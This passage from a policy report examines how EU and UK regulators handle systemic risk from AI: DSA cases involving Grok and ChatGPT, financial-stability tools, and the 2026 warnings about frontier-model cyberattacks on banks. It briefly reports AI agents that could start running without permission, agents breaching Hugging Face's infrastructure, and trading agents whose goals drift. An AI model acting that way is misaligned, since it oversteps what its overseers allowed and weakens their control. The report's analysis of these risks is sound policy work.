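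The ban was largely a reaction to an incident. Lawmakers added it to the bill that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Parliament backed it in March 2026, two months after the Commission opened the Grok case. Nobody had asked for a new law after combining several platforms' risk reports and noticing a growing danger. Vergnolle wonders whether the EU needed another rule when it could have enforced its existing ones.

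She has a good case for Grok, since X already had to assess and reduce the risk of illegal images, but not for most nudification sites, which are too small for the DSA's strictest rules. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that the ten leading sites together had just over six million visits from the EU in October, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Even if each visit had come from a different person, the ten sites combined would have had less than a sixth of the users that a single service needs to be designated under those rules. The ban applies to these sites whatever their size.

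An incident led to the ban, but the ban also differs from an incident-based law because a company breaks it by offering the tool, even if nobody has used the tool on a photograph yet.

On the day the EU ban on AI nudification apps began to apply, the Commission used the DSA to support it. According to *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta whether they had assessed the risk of spreading these apps and what they were doing about it. This is a sensible use of the systemic rules because, although there may be hundreds of small apps, most people find them through a few large services that the Commission already supervises. The ban also helps, since an app store can no longer dispute whether such an app is legal.

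Nine of the ten leading sites were still online that afternoon, and neither law had yet made much difference to people who wanted to use them. However, it was the ban's first day, too early to judge it fairly.

### When a model is part of a platform

A chatbot inside a large platform can fall under both the DSA and the AI Act. According to Recital 118 of the AI Act, an AI model built into a designated platform or search engine is subject to the DSA's risk-management system. The corresponding duties in the AI Act "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks appear that the DSA does not cover.

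The idea is to spare companies from assessing the same risk twice. This makes sense for risks like election disinformation, which depend on how a platform distributes what a model writes, but less so for biological weapons or loss of control. The DSA mentions public security and public health, but its rules are about online services, and a platform's staff may have no way to test a model for dangerous knowledge. The exception in the recital should cover these cases, though only after someone identifies the risk that was missed.

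X's reports did not mention its chatbot, Grok, so if the AI Office had presumed that X had dealt with the risk, it would have relied on an assessment that did not exist. The presumption also appears in a recital, which helps to interpret a law but creates no duties. The AI Office could reasonably refuse to apply the presumption to a platform that had left the model out of its assessment.

On August 31, 2026, the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as the first chatbot to be designated. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

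The DSA defines a search engine as a service that can in principle search all websites. ChatGPT could not do that when it first appeared, but it can now. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report that its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the DSA's threshold for very large search engines. They had argued three years earlier for classifying ChatGPT as a search engine.

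They also point out that only some ChatGPT users use its search function, and they read the new duties as applying to search. Someone who asks ChatGPT about chest pain may therefore have more protection if it looks up the answer online than if it answers the same question from its training. The Commission will have to work out the details as it supervises OpenAI.

A threshold based on user numbers does not bring every widely used system under the DSA. The triage model that a hundred hospitals share is not an online platform or a search engine, so the DSA would not apply to it even if those hospitals treated 45 million people a month.

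### Criticisms and replies

#### No definition

Critics object that the DSA never defines systemic risk. Article 34 lists four kinds of harm but does not say what makes them systemic. Unsafe toys on Temu, for example, are a serious harm, but they would not qualify under Kaufman and Scott's definition for finance because they are unlikely to make the whole toy trade collapse. In practice, "systemic risk" in the DSA seems to mean little more than the risk of a large harm connected with how a large service works.

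In its defence, a loose definition can cover things that lawmakers did not foresee. ChatGPT did not exist when they drafted the DSA, and Vermeulen and Lemoine see its designation as evidence that the law can adapt. The Commission's decisions also give companies some idea of what it expects. After the Temu case, a marketplace knows that it needs evidence about its own products. But such decisions may take years, and meanwhile a company can choose a convenient interpretation.

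#### Companies assess themselves

Vergnolle asks how useful self-assessment can be if platforms decide which services to include. The Center for Countering Digital Hate replies in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026) that the Commission no longer accepts companies' assessments without question. The Commission has fined Temu and criticised the assessments of four pornography sites. It has also preliminarily found that Meta's assessment of children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram was "incomplete and arbitrary" because the company gave too little weight to outside evidence.

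This reply is partly right, because the Commission can clearly recognise a bad assessment when it investigates one. But the flaw in X's case was easier to spot than in any of these, and finding it didn't require mystery shoppers. Everyone who used the network could see Grok, and the reports didn't name it. The Commission opened its investigation only after the images had spread, so better assessments would not be enough unless someone read them promptly and compared them with the service.

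Article 35 of the DSA requires the European Board for Digital Services and the Commission to publish a yearly report that draws together the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks across all the designated services, with the best ways to reduce them. The AI Act has no equivalent. The DSA report can use sources other than the companies' risk assessments, so it may cover risks that a company left out. But it does not limit the total risk or change any platform's duties when that risk grows.

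#### Political discretion

The Commission chooses which companies to investigate and how quickly, and it negotiates with the governments that defend them. On September 24, the US Department of Justice announced in *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) that it wanted to support X and Elon Musk in their legal challenge to the €120 million fine. The Commission might hesitate to fine X again if it feared a trade dispute.

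A Commission spokesman said that it enforces the law "objectively, transparently and with a solid case" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Its record gives this some support, since it has acted against both Chinese and American companies, and X can ask a court to annul the fine. The Grok case has been slow, given that people made the images in a few weeks, but the delay is not good evidence of political pressure. The investigation behind X's first fine took two years, and the Commission was about as slow with Temu.

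## How financial regulators oversee AI used in finance

Financial regulators have been trying to control systemic risk for much longer than the officials who enforce the Digital Services Act, and their powers go well beyond asking companies for assessments. They can make banks hold more capital, halt trading on an exchange or lend to a bank that has run out of cash. In December 2025, the scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board published a report by Cecchetti and colleagues, who concluded, with some qualifications, that such tools would still work once AI is common throughout finance.

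### Five sources of systemic risk

Cecchetti and colleagues start from five weaknesses that finance had long before AI, and examine how AI could make each of them worse.

- **Liquidity mismatch.** Banks promise depositors their money on demand but lend it out for years, so even a sound bank cannot repay everyone at once. Depositors rarely think about this until they hear bad news. A viral deepfake could supply the news, and so could the discovery of a flaw in a model that many banks trusted.
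- **Common exposures.** Many institutions can depend on the same thing, as they did on American mortgages before 2008. A shared AI model is an exposure of this kind, but traditional stress tests, which track what banks owe one another, do not capture it well.
- **Interconnectedness.** Institutions are linked in chains or around a hub, and trouble spreads along the links. A few AI providers could become hubs for thousands of firms.
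- **Lack of substitutes.** Some vital services have very few suppliers, such as Visa and Mastercard for card payments. A leading AI model costs so much to develop that few new suppliers appear, and customers find it expensive to switch.
- **Leverage.** Investors who borrow increase both their gains and their losses. They tend to borrow more in a boom and sell in a hurry in a bust. If their models react alike, both swings get bigger.

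Cecchetti and colleagues then list eleven features of AI in order of importance. The difficulty of monitoring AI comes first and contributes to all five weaknesses. The concentration of providers and the uniformity of models come next, and each contributes to four. These counts do not measure how severe the effects are, so a feature that contributes to two weaknesses could be more dangerous than one that contributes to four.

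### Shared models and simultaneous selling

Suppose twenty hedge funds use the same AI model to choose investments and have all bought the same shares as a result. Each fund holds €100 million of the shares, bought with €20 million of its own money and €80 million of borrowed money, and its lenders limit its holdings to five times its own money.

Bad news then lowers the share price by 2%. Each fund now holds €98 million of shares and still owes €80 million, so its own money has shrunk from €20 million to €18 million. It can hold at most five times that, or €90 million, so it must sell €8 million of shares.

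One fund could do this without much effect on the price, but the twenty funds together sell €160 million. If every €100 million of sales lowers the price by 1%, the price drops another 1.6%, which forces the funds to sell again. Each round of sales is smaller than the last. By the end, the price has fallen about 6.5% in all and each fund has lost 29% of its own money. If only two of the funds had held the shares, the price would have fallen about 2.2% and those two would have lost 11%.

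The shared model causes the common exposure, and leverage turns that exposure into forced sales. Speed makes the problem worse because automated funds could go through all these rounds of selling before a human investor noticed that the shares were cheap and bought some.

There is little evidence so far that this would cause a lasting crisis. Fast automated trading has already produced "flash crashes", such as the one in American stock index futures on May 6, 2010, but Cecchetti and colleagues note that prices recovered quickly and few institutions suffered. Herding isn't new either, since the four largest suppliers of financial risk management systems already have more than half the market. Copies of a model also don't always act together. The language-model investors that Anand and colleagues simulated sometimes made different decisions. But once prices have fallen, funds with large debts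 may have to sell regardless of what their models recommend.

### One supplier under many banks

Suppose forty banks use one company's AI model to check payments for fraud. Some have a contract with the company directly, while others bought fraud software that uses the model. The model then goes offline, perhaps because of a faulty update, an attack, or a court ruling on the company's use of copyrighted training data.

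Each bank has to either let payments through unchecked or hold them back, and most hold them back. This can leave even a bank that never used the model short of cash. Suppose it has €1 billion in cash, expects €5 billion from other banks that day and has to pay out €5.5 billion. If half of the incoming money fails to arrive, it is €2 billion short, even though its loans are sound. It then delays its own payments, and other banks run short too. Customers waiting for their wages may begin to worry about their savings.

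The forty banks cannot easily switch suppliers, because they would all need a new one on the same morning. A competitor might not have enough computing capacity for all of them, and the staff who once checked payments by hand may have left.

More real evidence supports this chain than simultaneous selling, although it mostly concerns ordinary technology. Suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual report under the EU's financial technology law (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows computers, and somebody had to repair each one by hand.

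In November 2026, the European Central Bank (ECB) published a study that looks at AI suppliers, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026). One of its main findings is that firms can share a risk even if they use AI for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). If one bank uses a model for fraud checks and another uses the same model for credit scores, both lose the service when the provider fails. A bank that uses no AI can still be exposed if it lends to companies that depend on it. About 20% of EU businesses used some form of AI in 2025, up 6.5 percentage points in a year.

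Weistroffer relied on recent surveys, evidence from banks and funds, and new research. The surveys use different definitions and questions, so they are a poor basis for estimating how many banks would stop working if a particular model failed.

*Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI* (Milliken and Seers) reports that central banks also worry about high AI share prices and heavy borrowing by AI companies. These risks come from investing in AI rather than from using it.

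### Adjusting the tools regulators already have

Cecchetti and colleagues would mostly adapt existing tools to AI, though their proposals for labels and for sharing losses would be new.

| Tool | In use today? | Proposed change for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capital requirements | Yes, mainly for banks | Take account of AI failures and AI-enabled attacks |
| Liquidity requirements | Yes, mainly for banks | Prepare for faster withdrawals |
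| Circuit breakers | Yes, in many markets | Cover more trading and act more often |
| Central bank lending | Yes, mainly to banks | Lend faster and to more kinds of firm |
| Labels on products that use AI | Proposed | Disclose when and how a product uses AI |
| Loss-sharing by AI providers | Proposed | Give providers a stake in the outcome |
| Minimum understanding of AI | Proposed | Require firms to understand the AI they use |

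Capital absorbs losses whatever their cause. Regulators could require all banks to hold more capital against technology failures, or require extra from a single bank that uses AI carelessly. For hedge funds, the nearest equivalent is a limit on borrowing. If the twenty funds had to pay for 40% of their shares with their own money instead of 20%, and kept to that ratio, the same bad news would lower the price by about 2.8% instead of 6.5%.

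A bank must also hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. If regulators assume that customers would take out 10% of €100 billion in deposits, the bank needs €10 billion. With software that moves people's savings automatically, 20% might be a more realistic assumption. The bank would then need €20 billion, leaving it €10 billion less to lend. Regulators were already reconsidering these assumptions in 2025 because online banking lets customers withdraw deposits so quickly.

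A circuit breaker halts trading when a price moves past a set limit. In the hedge fund example, a halt after the second fall would give other investors time to see that the shares were cheap. But it wouldn't reduce the funds' debts, so they would still have to sell when trading resumed. Cecchetti and colleagues cite research showing that halts can calm a market, but that prices swing more as they approach the limit, which makes a halt more likely. Trading may also move to a country without such limits.

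Central bank lending would help most in the payments example. The bank that was €2 billion short could borrow against its sound loans and make its payments, which would stop the shortage from spreading. But the other forty banks would still have no fraud checks. Central banks may also need to lend to firms other than banks, as the Bank of England has been able to do since January 2025. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that central banks might use AI to lend faster than people can.

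Labels would show customers when a fund uses AI to choose investments or an insurer uses it to set prices. This may help savers, but a regulator looking for common exposures would need to know which model each firm uses.

The boldest proposal is to make AI providers bear some of the losses. Lenders already require home buyers to put up some of their own money, and investors expect hedge fund managers to put most of their wealth into their own funds. Cecchetti and colleagues do not say what share AI providers should bear. If the provider in the payments example had to bear 10% of a €1 billion loss, it would lose €100 million, which would give it a financial reason to test its updates properly.

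Such a rule would first need clear law on who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. It would also need a different regulator, because the EU's macroprudential authorities have no power over AI providers, which are not financial institutions. Providers might then insure against their share of the losses, and Cecchetti and colleagues warn that this could build up new risks at the insurers.

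### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets financial regulators oversee technology suppliers that the financial system cannot easily do without. To identify these suppliers, regulators consider a supplier's importance to the system, its role in essential financial activities and whether customers could find an alternative. The AI Act's criteria do not include these factors.

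DORA also requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and give it to regulators on request. Of all the requirements in these laws, this one comes closest to providing the map of shared suppliers that the hundred hospitals lack.

In November 2025, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designated 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). The authority in charge of a supplier can inspect it, demand information, recommend changes and, in some circumstances, impose financial penalties. Banks remain responsible for managing the risks from their own suppliers.

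In the United Kingdom, the Treasury designates critical third parties, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority jointly oversee them. The first four designations took effect in July 2026 and covered units of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. On November 17 the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The regulators oversee only the services that matter to the whole financial system, such as certain technology platforms, and the government expects the list to stay short.

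As of early December 2026, neither regime had designated a company that mainly develops AI models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Some of the designated cloud companies sell access to AI models, so regulators may reach part of the market through them. Officials said at a conference in Paris on December 2 that specialist AI developers would probably meet DORA's criteria in future, but there is no timetable for designating them. Marc Andries, who helps direct oversight under DORA, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining, perhaps because banks would be more comfortable buying from a supervised supplier.

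Even if regulators designated AI developers, the regime would protect against outages much better than against shared tools that lead many investors to act alike. DORA aims to keep services running, and Cecchetti and colleagues note that it does not contemplate systemic risks that the suppliers themselves create. (They also describe DORA's oversight as limited to cloud computing, which is hard to reconcile with the officials' plans for AI developers.) BlackRock, for example, sells investment technology called Aladdin to other financial institutions, and an outage would clearly concern the British regulators. But a shared investment tool could also do damage without malfunctioning, if it led many investors to sell the same shares.

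Although the EU's list includes some European subsidiaries of American companies, Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators may have limited control over cloud providers. British regulators are still consulting on how to recover the cost of their oversight, with responses due by January 19, 2027 (Financial News, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*, 2026).

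The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has concentrated on the firms that use AI. In June 2026 it began consulting on twelve governance and risk management principles for financial institutions that adopt AI, summarised by the Spanish research foundation Funcas (2026). These principles are microprudential in Borio's sense because they address individual institutions. They could make each of the forty banks more careful without preventing them all from choosing the same supplier.

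### Agents that trade and pay

Overseeing suppliers also does not settle what happens when AI makes financial decisions by itself. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a European Central Bank conference that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She added that firms could not realistically keep a person involved in everything an agent does (Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*).

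Breeden said that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Trading agents that respond to the same trigger in similar ways could worsen a market panic, especially if their goals have drifted from the ones their owners set. She argued that regulators should therefore ask both whether each firm uses its models well and whether the financial system can observe and contain the agents' combined behaviour.

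The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to simulate which design choices make AI agents herd. Breeden also suggested building public policy goals into the agents' objectives, and a market-wide "kill switch" that could limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Such a switch might be hard to use well, because if AI agents were also the main buyers in a falling market, turning them all off could leave nobody to buy.

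AI agents that make payments raise more ordinary legal questions. An agent told to keep the fridge full might order far too much milk. Regulators and companies would need rules on how customers authorise a series of purchases, who pays for a mistake and how to settle disputes. The British government plans to consult on these questions.

Seers (2026), a Reuters reporter, described the speech as a possible shift after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing frameworks were sufficient. As recently as April, the Bank had rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Reuters reported that Breeden had signalled a need for AI-specific rules, but she said only that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks "may be needed"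 and did not propose any particular rule.

### Whether recalibration is enough

Cecchetti and colleagues wrote that existing tools, with some recalibration, are "likely sufficient" to keep the financial system resilient. The best argument for this view is that many of these tools work without anyone predicting what AI will do. A limit on borrowing would protect the hedge funds whether prices first fell because of a faulty model or a war. The AI Act's approach requires someone to identify a model's dangers in advance, which is much harder.

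Cecchetti and colleagues make a large exception to their conclusion that existing tools are likely sufficient. They say that concentrated providers, uniform models and more cyberattacks may require "fundamental changes beyond the current prudential framework". Concentration and uniformity rank second and third on their list of AI's most important features. They also based their view on developments up to autumn 2025 and warned that later ones might require an entirely new approach. By June 2026, Breeden was saying that progress appeared to have accelerated over the previous six months and that central banks had been surprised.

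The payments example shows why the exception matters. Doubling the bank's capital would not help it check its payments. The bank would need a second supplier that could take over at once, trained staff, or an agreement with another bank to provide its basic services, none of which involves recalibrating capital or liquidity rules.

The tools also work better for banks than for other investors. In the hedge fund example, a borrowing limit provided most of the benefit, but Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge that the EU is still developing its macroprudential framework for firms other than banks. The ECB's November 2026 *Financial Stability Review* called for a "macroprudential lens" across the rules for these firms. Until the EU has such rules, AI could cause the most trouble among these firms, which regulators have the fewest tools to oversee.

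Even for banks, regulators do not know how far to adjust the requirements. They can raise the countercyclical capital buffer as lending booms and lower it in a crisis, much as Crockett wanted. No similar requirement rises as more banks adopt the same model, and regulators would need a way to measure that dependence before they could create one. DORA's registers record banks' contracts, but not whether two banks' models make the same mistakes. Regulators would need tests like those of Kim and colleagues to find that out.

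Supervisors would need more staff and computing power to run such tests. Cecchetti and colleagues recommend that supervisors develop their own AI where possible, because those who buy commercial tools may come to rely on the industry's assurances, as supervisors did with complex derivatives before 2008. A supervisor who used the same model as the banks might also miss the same errors as they do.

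## The 2026 warnings about AI-enabled cyberattacks on finance

In May 2026, financial authorities in Britain and the EU began telling firms to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, without waiting for an incident. Two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were much better than earlier ones at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks. Banks, exchanges and payment companies use much of the same software, so a single flaw could affect many of them at once.

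### What the models could do

Both models had appeared by April, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluated GPT-5.5. Andrew Bailey (2026), governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a July 9 letter that Mythos was the first model to show this level of skill but was no longer the only one.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) summarizes AISI's results. Two years earlier, the best models could complete only short, self-contained hacking tasks. GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to complete an AISI challenge that involved working out how a piece of software functions, compared with about 12 hours for a human expert. The newest models were the first to complete both of AISI's harder simulations of an attack on a small company's network.

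Nobody was defending those simulated networks, however, so the Bank concluded that the tests did not show AI could reliably attack a well-defended target unnoticed. It also cited the evaluation group METR, which found in May that leading companies' internal AI agents could plausibly start running without permission but could not do so robustly.

The ESRB was less cautious, describing the models in its *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) as capable of "autonomously executing full-scale cyber-attacks". AISI's tests alone do not establish this for a target as well defended as a large bank. But in July, OpenAI's agents broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, so they were able to breach a real company's network.

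### The sequence of warnings

The Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury issued a joint statement in May. It set out practical steps in five areas:

- Boards should understand the risk and pay for the work it requires.
- Firms should find, rank and fix flaws faster, with automation where appropriate.
- They should keep track of software and services that come from outside, including open-source software, which anyone can use and modify.
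- They should limit what an intruder could reach.
- They should be able to recover quickly.

The statement created no new regime, because all of these steps fall within rules on resilience that firms already had to follow.

In the EU, the ESRB's General Board raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The board adopted its warning on June 25 and published it on July 7. On the same day, the ECB wrote to the chief executives of the largest euro-area banks, which it supervises directly, and gave them until October 31 to submit action plans.

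Also on July 7, 2026, the Bank of England published its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026*. The committee, Britain's macroprudential authority, endorsed the joint statement and judged that AI could pose material risks to financial stability.

On July 31, the European Supervisory Authorities, the EU's supervisors for banking, insurance and securities markets, warned about attacks on shared infrastructure in their *ESA Statement on frontier AI models* (2026). They encouraged firms to improve how they prevent, detect and manage such attacks.

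On August 31, the Financial Stability Board told the G20 countries that cyber risk from frontier AI was the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). Bailey chairs that board too, so its judgment was not entirely independent.

Authorities were still worried at the end of the year. In the November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the committee wrote that AI agents and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had become more sophisticated since July. On December 3, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on big technology companies' poor patching. A day later, iefimerida.gr's *Κίνδυνος τριπλού σοκ για το ευρωπαϊκό χρηματοπιστωτικό σύστημα*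 (2026) reported that the ESRB had raised a new alarm about financial stability, including the threat from cyberattacks and AI.

### How more flaws could become a crisis

The ESRB's concern starts with patches, the updates that fix flaws in software. Researchers who find a flaw often give the software's maker about 90 days to produce a patch before they make the flaw public. Banks then test the patch, because an update that works elsewhere can break their systems.

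AI strains this routine by finding more flaws, which means more patches to install, and by shortening the time available to install them, because preparing an attack used to take experts days or weeks and can now take a model minutes or hours. The ESRB calls this a "collapse of defensive time buffers".

Suppose a bank receives 40 critical patches a month and has the staff to test 50. If AI doubles the number of patches to 80, the bank falls behind by 30 a month and has 180 waiting after half a year. It could instead install the extra 30 without testing them. Suppose one in 500 tested patches causes an outage, compared with one in 50 untested patches. Even with no attacks, the bank would then go from about one outage a year to more than eight.

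The Bank of England treats patching itself as a possible source of systemic risk. A faulty update can cause widespread disruption even without an attack, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024 when it disabled millions of computers.

Crockett described a similar problem for banks in a recession, when caution that makes sense for one bank can also hurt them all. A bank that installs every patch within hours is safer from attackers, but if forty banks install the same faulty patch on the same morning, all forty go down. Having a few banks install a patch first would reveal the fault, though it would leave the others open to attack for longer.

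The effects of an attack or a bad patch could then spread beyond the banks it hit. A bank that cannot make payments leaves other banks short of cash, and customers may not know whose systems are safe. The ESRB warns that this could end in a loss of confidence in the whole financial system.

The ESRB also lists three imbalances that make the problem harder. Attackers gain from AI sooner than defenders, who must keep services running and obey regulations while they adapt. Large banks can afford specialists that small banks cannot, and a weak bank can endanger the others connected to it. Finally, the leading AI companies are outside the EU, so European banks depend on them for the best defensive tools.

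The Bank of England believes that how severe AI-enabled cyberattacks become will depend on how fast the models improve, how quickly attackers obtain them and how quickly firms adapt. Its committee considered three scenarios.

| | AI and attackers | Defenders | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | Attacking skills improve and spread slowly | Firms fix flaws faster than attackers can use them | Constant patching, some outages and reliance on a few AI companies |
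| Middle case | Models improve but cannot reliably attack well-defended targets by themselves | Large firms adapt, while some smaller firms and suppliers lag behind | Trouble at a shared supplier, or in energy or telecoms, hits several firms together |
| Worst case | Models improve fast and attackers soon get them | Firms adapt too slowly and unfixed flaws pile up | Attacks on several firms at once disrupt payments and trading |

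Firms have to patch much more often in all three scenarios, so spending on faster and safer patching would be useful even if the ESRB has overestimated what the models can do.

### What a warning can make people do

A warning is the weaker of the ESRB's two formal instruments, the other being a recommendation. A warning identifies a danger, and nobody has to reply to it. Under the regulation that created the ESRB, a recommendation proposes remedies and sets a timetable, and its recipients must act or explain why they have not. The ESRB then checks their answers and can tell the Council of the EU if it finds them inadequate. The June warning cites the regulation's articles on issuing and publishing warnings, but not the one on following up recommendations.

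The warning is also general, meaning that the ESRB did not direct it at one country or supervisor. The ESRB mostly addresses financial authorities, asking them to account for the danger in their supervision, make sure important payment and settlement systems are protected, and check that the boards of financial firms take the problem seriously. It also asks public and private operators to review their security, and it wants measures that would give the EU and its member states adequate access to new models. It promises to reassess the risk every quarter.

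None of these requests has a deadline. The only date in the warning is one the ECB had set for banks, which it could do because it supervises them. The change from "elevated" to "severe" had no automatic effect either. It did not require any bank to add staff or backup systems, whereas a higher countercyclical buffer requires banks to hold more capital.

In December 2021, the ESRB recommended that European authorities set up a framework to coordinate their response to a major cross-border cyber incident. They did so, and can now use it to exchange information and coordinate. The ESRB could likewise recommend that every supervisor find out, by a fixed date, which software its banks share.

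Starting with a warning was still defensible. In June, the authorities knew that the danger was growing but had little evidence about which remedies would work, and a formal timetable for the wrong remedy could have wasted the time of scarce security staff. A public warning can also reinforce what supervisors do under their own powers, as the ECB's letter did.

### Tests that hit several firms at once

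The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, whose members include Bailey and Breeden, wants stress tests to put more weight on disruptions that hit several firms at once. Testing firms separately can overstate their resilience, because each firm assumes its suppliers will be free to help.

Suppose forty banks depend on a payments supplier with ten repair teams, and each team needs a day to restore one bank. Each bank could pass its own test by recovering in a day. But if all forty failed together, the supplier could restore only ten a day, and the last ten would wait four days. A regulator who reviewed only the banks' individual test results could miss this delay.

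The authorities have begun to run such tests. In October, a British industry group simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). An exercise planned for December would examine how the authorities coordinate when several AI-related incidents happen at once. The Bank will also include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 test of how firms cope with cyberattacks and outages.

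METR estimated in early 2026 that the length of software tasks AI could complete had been doubling about every four months. At that rate, that length would grow eightfold in a year, so a scenario written in late 2026 could be out of date before banks are tested on it in 2027.

A test is also useful only if someone can fix the problems it reveals. The Bank is considering whether to expect more of the systems behind the most important services. One option is that firms could rebuild their systems from blank machines in an isolated environment. Another is a stand-in facility that would provide a minimum service while the main one is down. Either would help whether an attack, a bad patch or an ordinary fault caused the outage.

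### What changed at banks and supervisors

Supervisors have mostly changed what they ask of firms under existing rules. In Britain, the industry group that ran the October simulation issued guidance on AI in June, and the Bank is updating its programme of simulated attacks on financial firms. The Bank and the two other main regulators are consulting until February 26, 2027, on guidance about cyber risk. Business Quarter notes that the proposed guidance adds no new rules.

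There is less public information about banks. Bailey wrote that many firms already used AI to strengthen their defences, but that he could not give details about individual firms. HSBC paused nonmandatory changes to its systems to concentrate on security, according to a headline carried with EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks*. The article itself reports that in early December the ECB was assessing euro-area banks' action plans and had not yet sent them its findings.

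The ECB's latest annual review found cyber and technology deficiencies at 92% of lenders, and nearly three-quarters received poor scores, according to *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026). The figures cover cybersecurity and technology in general rather than resilience to AI-enabled attacks, but they suggest that many banks lacked some of the basic defences that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers the most effective protection in the near term.

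Access to the strongest models was uneven. According to Bailey, in July the developers restricted the most powerful versions to trusted partners, and he did not name any bank among them. That month the Bank of England started a forum for financial firms that had access to advanced models. It also includes regulators, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre. The Bank's *Frontier AI*, one of the forum's publications, explains how to design a "harness", the software around a model that lets a firm use it for defence in a controlled way.

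The ESRB and the Bank emphasized different sides of the access problem. The ESRB objected to limiting access to certain kinds of institution or certain countries because that would leave other banks behind and fragment the EU's single market. Bailey considered some restriction important because the same model can help attackers. Giving thousands of banks access would make a leak or a stolen account more likely.

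Giving access to software makers avoids part of this conflict, because one repair protects all of their customers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported fixing 423 bugs in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. The security company Palo Alto Networks found 75 problems in its own products for its May update, most of them by using AI. A small bank that uses either company's software and installs the updates benefits without having access to the AI.

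### More flaws and slow repairs

The increase in flaws had begun before the ESRB's warning. Palo Alto Networks' May update covered 26 publicly recorded flaws, compared with fewer than five in a typical month. There was less evidence of a matching rise in harm. Bailey wrote in July that people seemed to have used the new models mainly to find and fix flaws, although the ESRB noted that attackers were already using AI to improve their attacks.

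The number of flaws is a poor measure of the danger because attackers use only some of them. Banks do not know in advance which ones attackers will use. If they did, they would have far fewer flaws to fix urgently.

More flaws can also mean more attacks, even if attackers get no better at exploiting them. If attackers exploit one flaw in a hundred, an increase from 10,000 to 20,000 flaws would raise the number exploited from 100 to 200.

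Fixing a flaw takes many more steps than finding one. By May 22, according to the Bank of England, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, and had disclosed 1,596 of them, or about 7%, to the maintainers of 281 projects. Some of the rest may be false alarms, so someone has to check them. A real flaw then needs a patch, and each bank must work out which of its systems are affected before testing and installing the patch.

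Mozilla's record suggests that the main limit on fixing flaws is the number of people available to do it. A large organization can assign engineers to hundreds of bugs, while an open-source component that thousands of banks use may be maintained by a few volunteers. Better AI tools for finding flaws would only give those volunteers more to fix. The ESRB says a coordinated response needs to include open-source maintainers, but it has no budget or power to help them.

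None of this shows whether the warnings prevented anything. Finance had no system-wide cyber failure in the months before or after them. Criminals may also have lacked access to the strongest models.

### AI developers and software makers

Financial authorities can question a bank about its security patches and, in some cases, inspect a critical third party such as a cloud company, but they cannot make Anthropic or OpenAI delay a model, strengthen its safeguards or share it with a bank in Lisbon.

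In the EU, that gap partly reflects a division of labour. The AI Office supervises developers, and its Code of Practice makes cyber offence one of the risks they must assess. The ESRB refers to the AI Act in its warning and defines the Act's category of models with systemic risk, but makes no specific request to the AI Office. The two bodies are linked through the European Commission, which includes the AI Office and is represented on the ESRB. If a developer's tests show a jump in a model's hacking ability, it would be useful for the AI Office to tell financial supervisors before the model is released.

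In 2026, supervisors relied on less formal sources. Bailey says the Bank began focusing on the problem when Mythos was released, and the Bank took most of its evidence about the models from AISI, METR and the developers. Earlier in the year, 82% of respondents to the Bank's survey had already named cyberattacks among the top five risks to British finance, but the authorities learned from outside sources how quickly AI was changing that risk.

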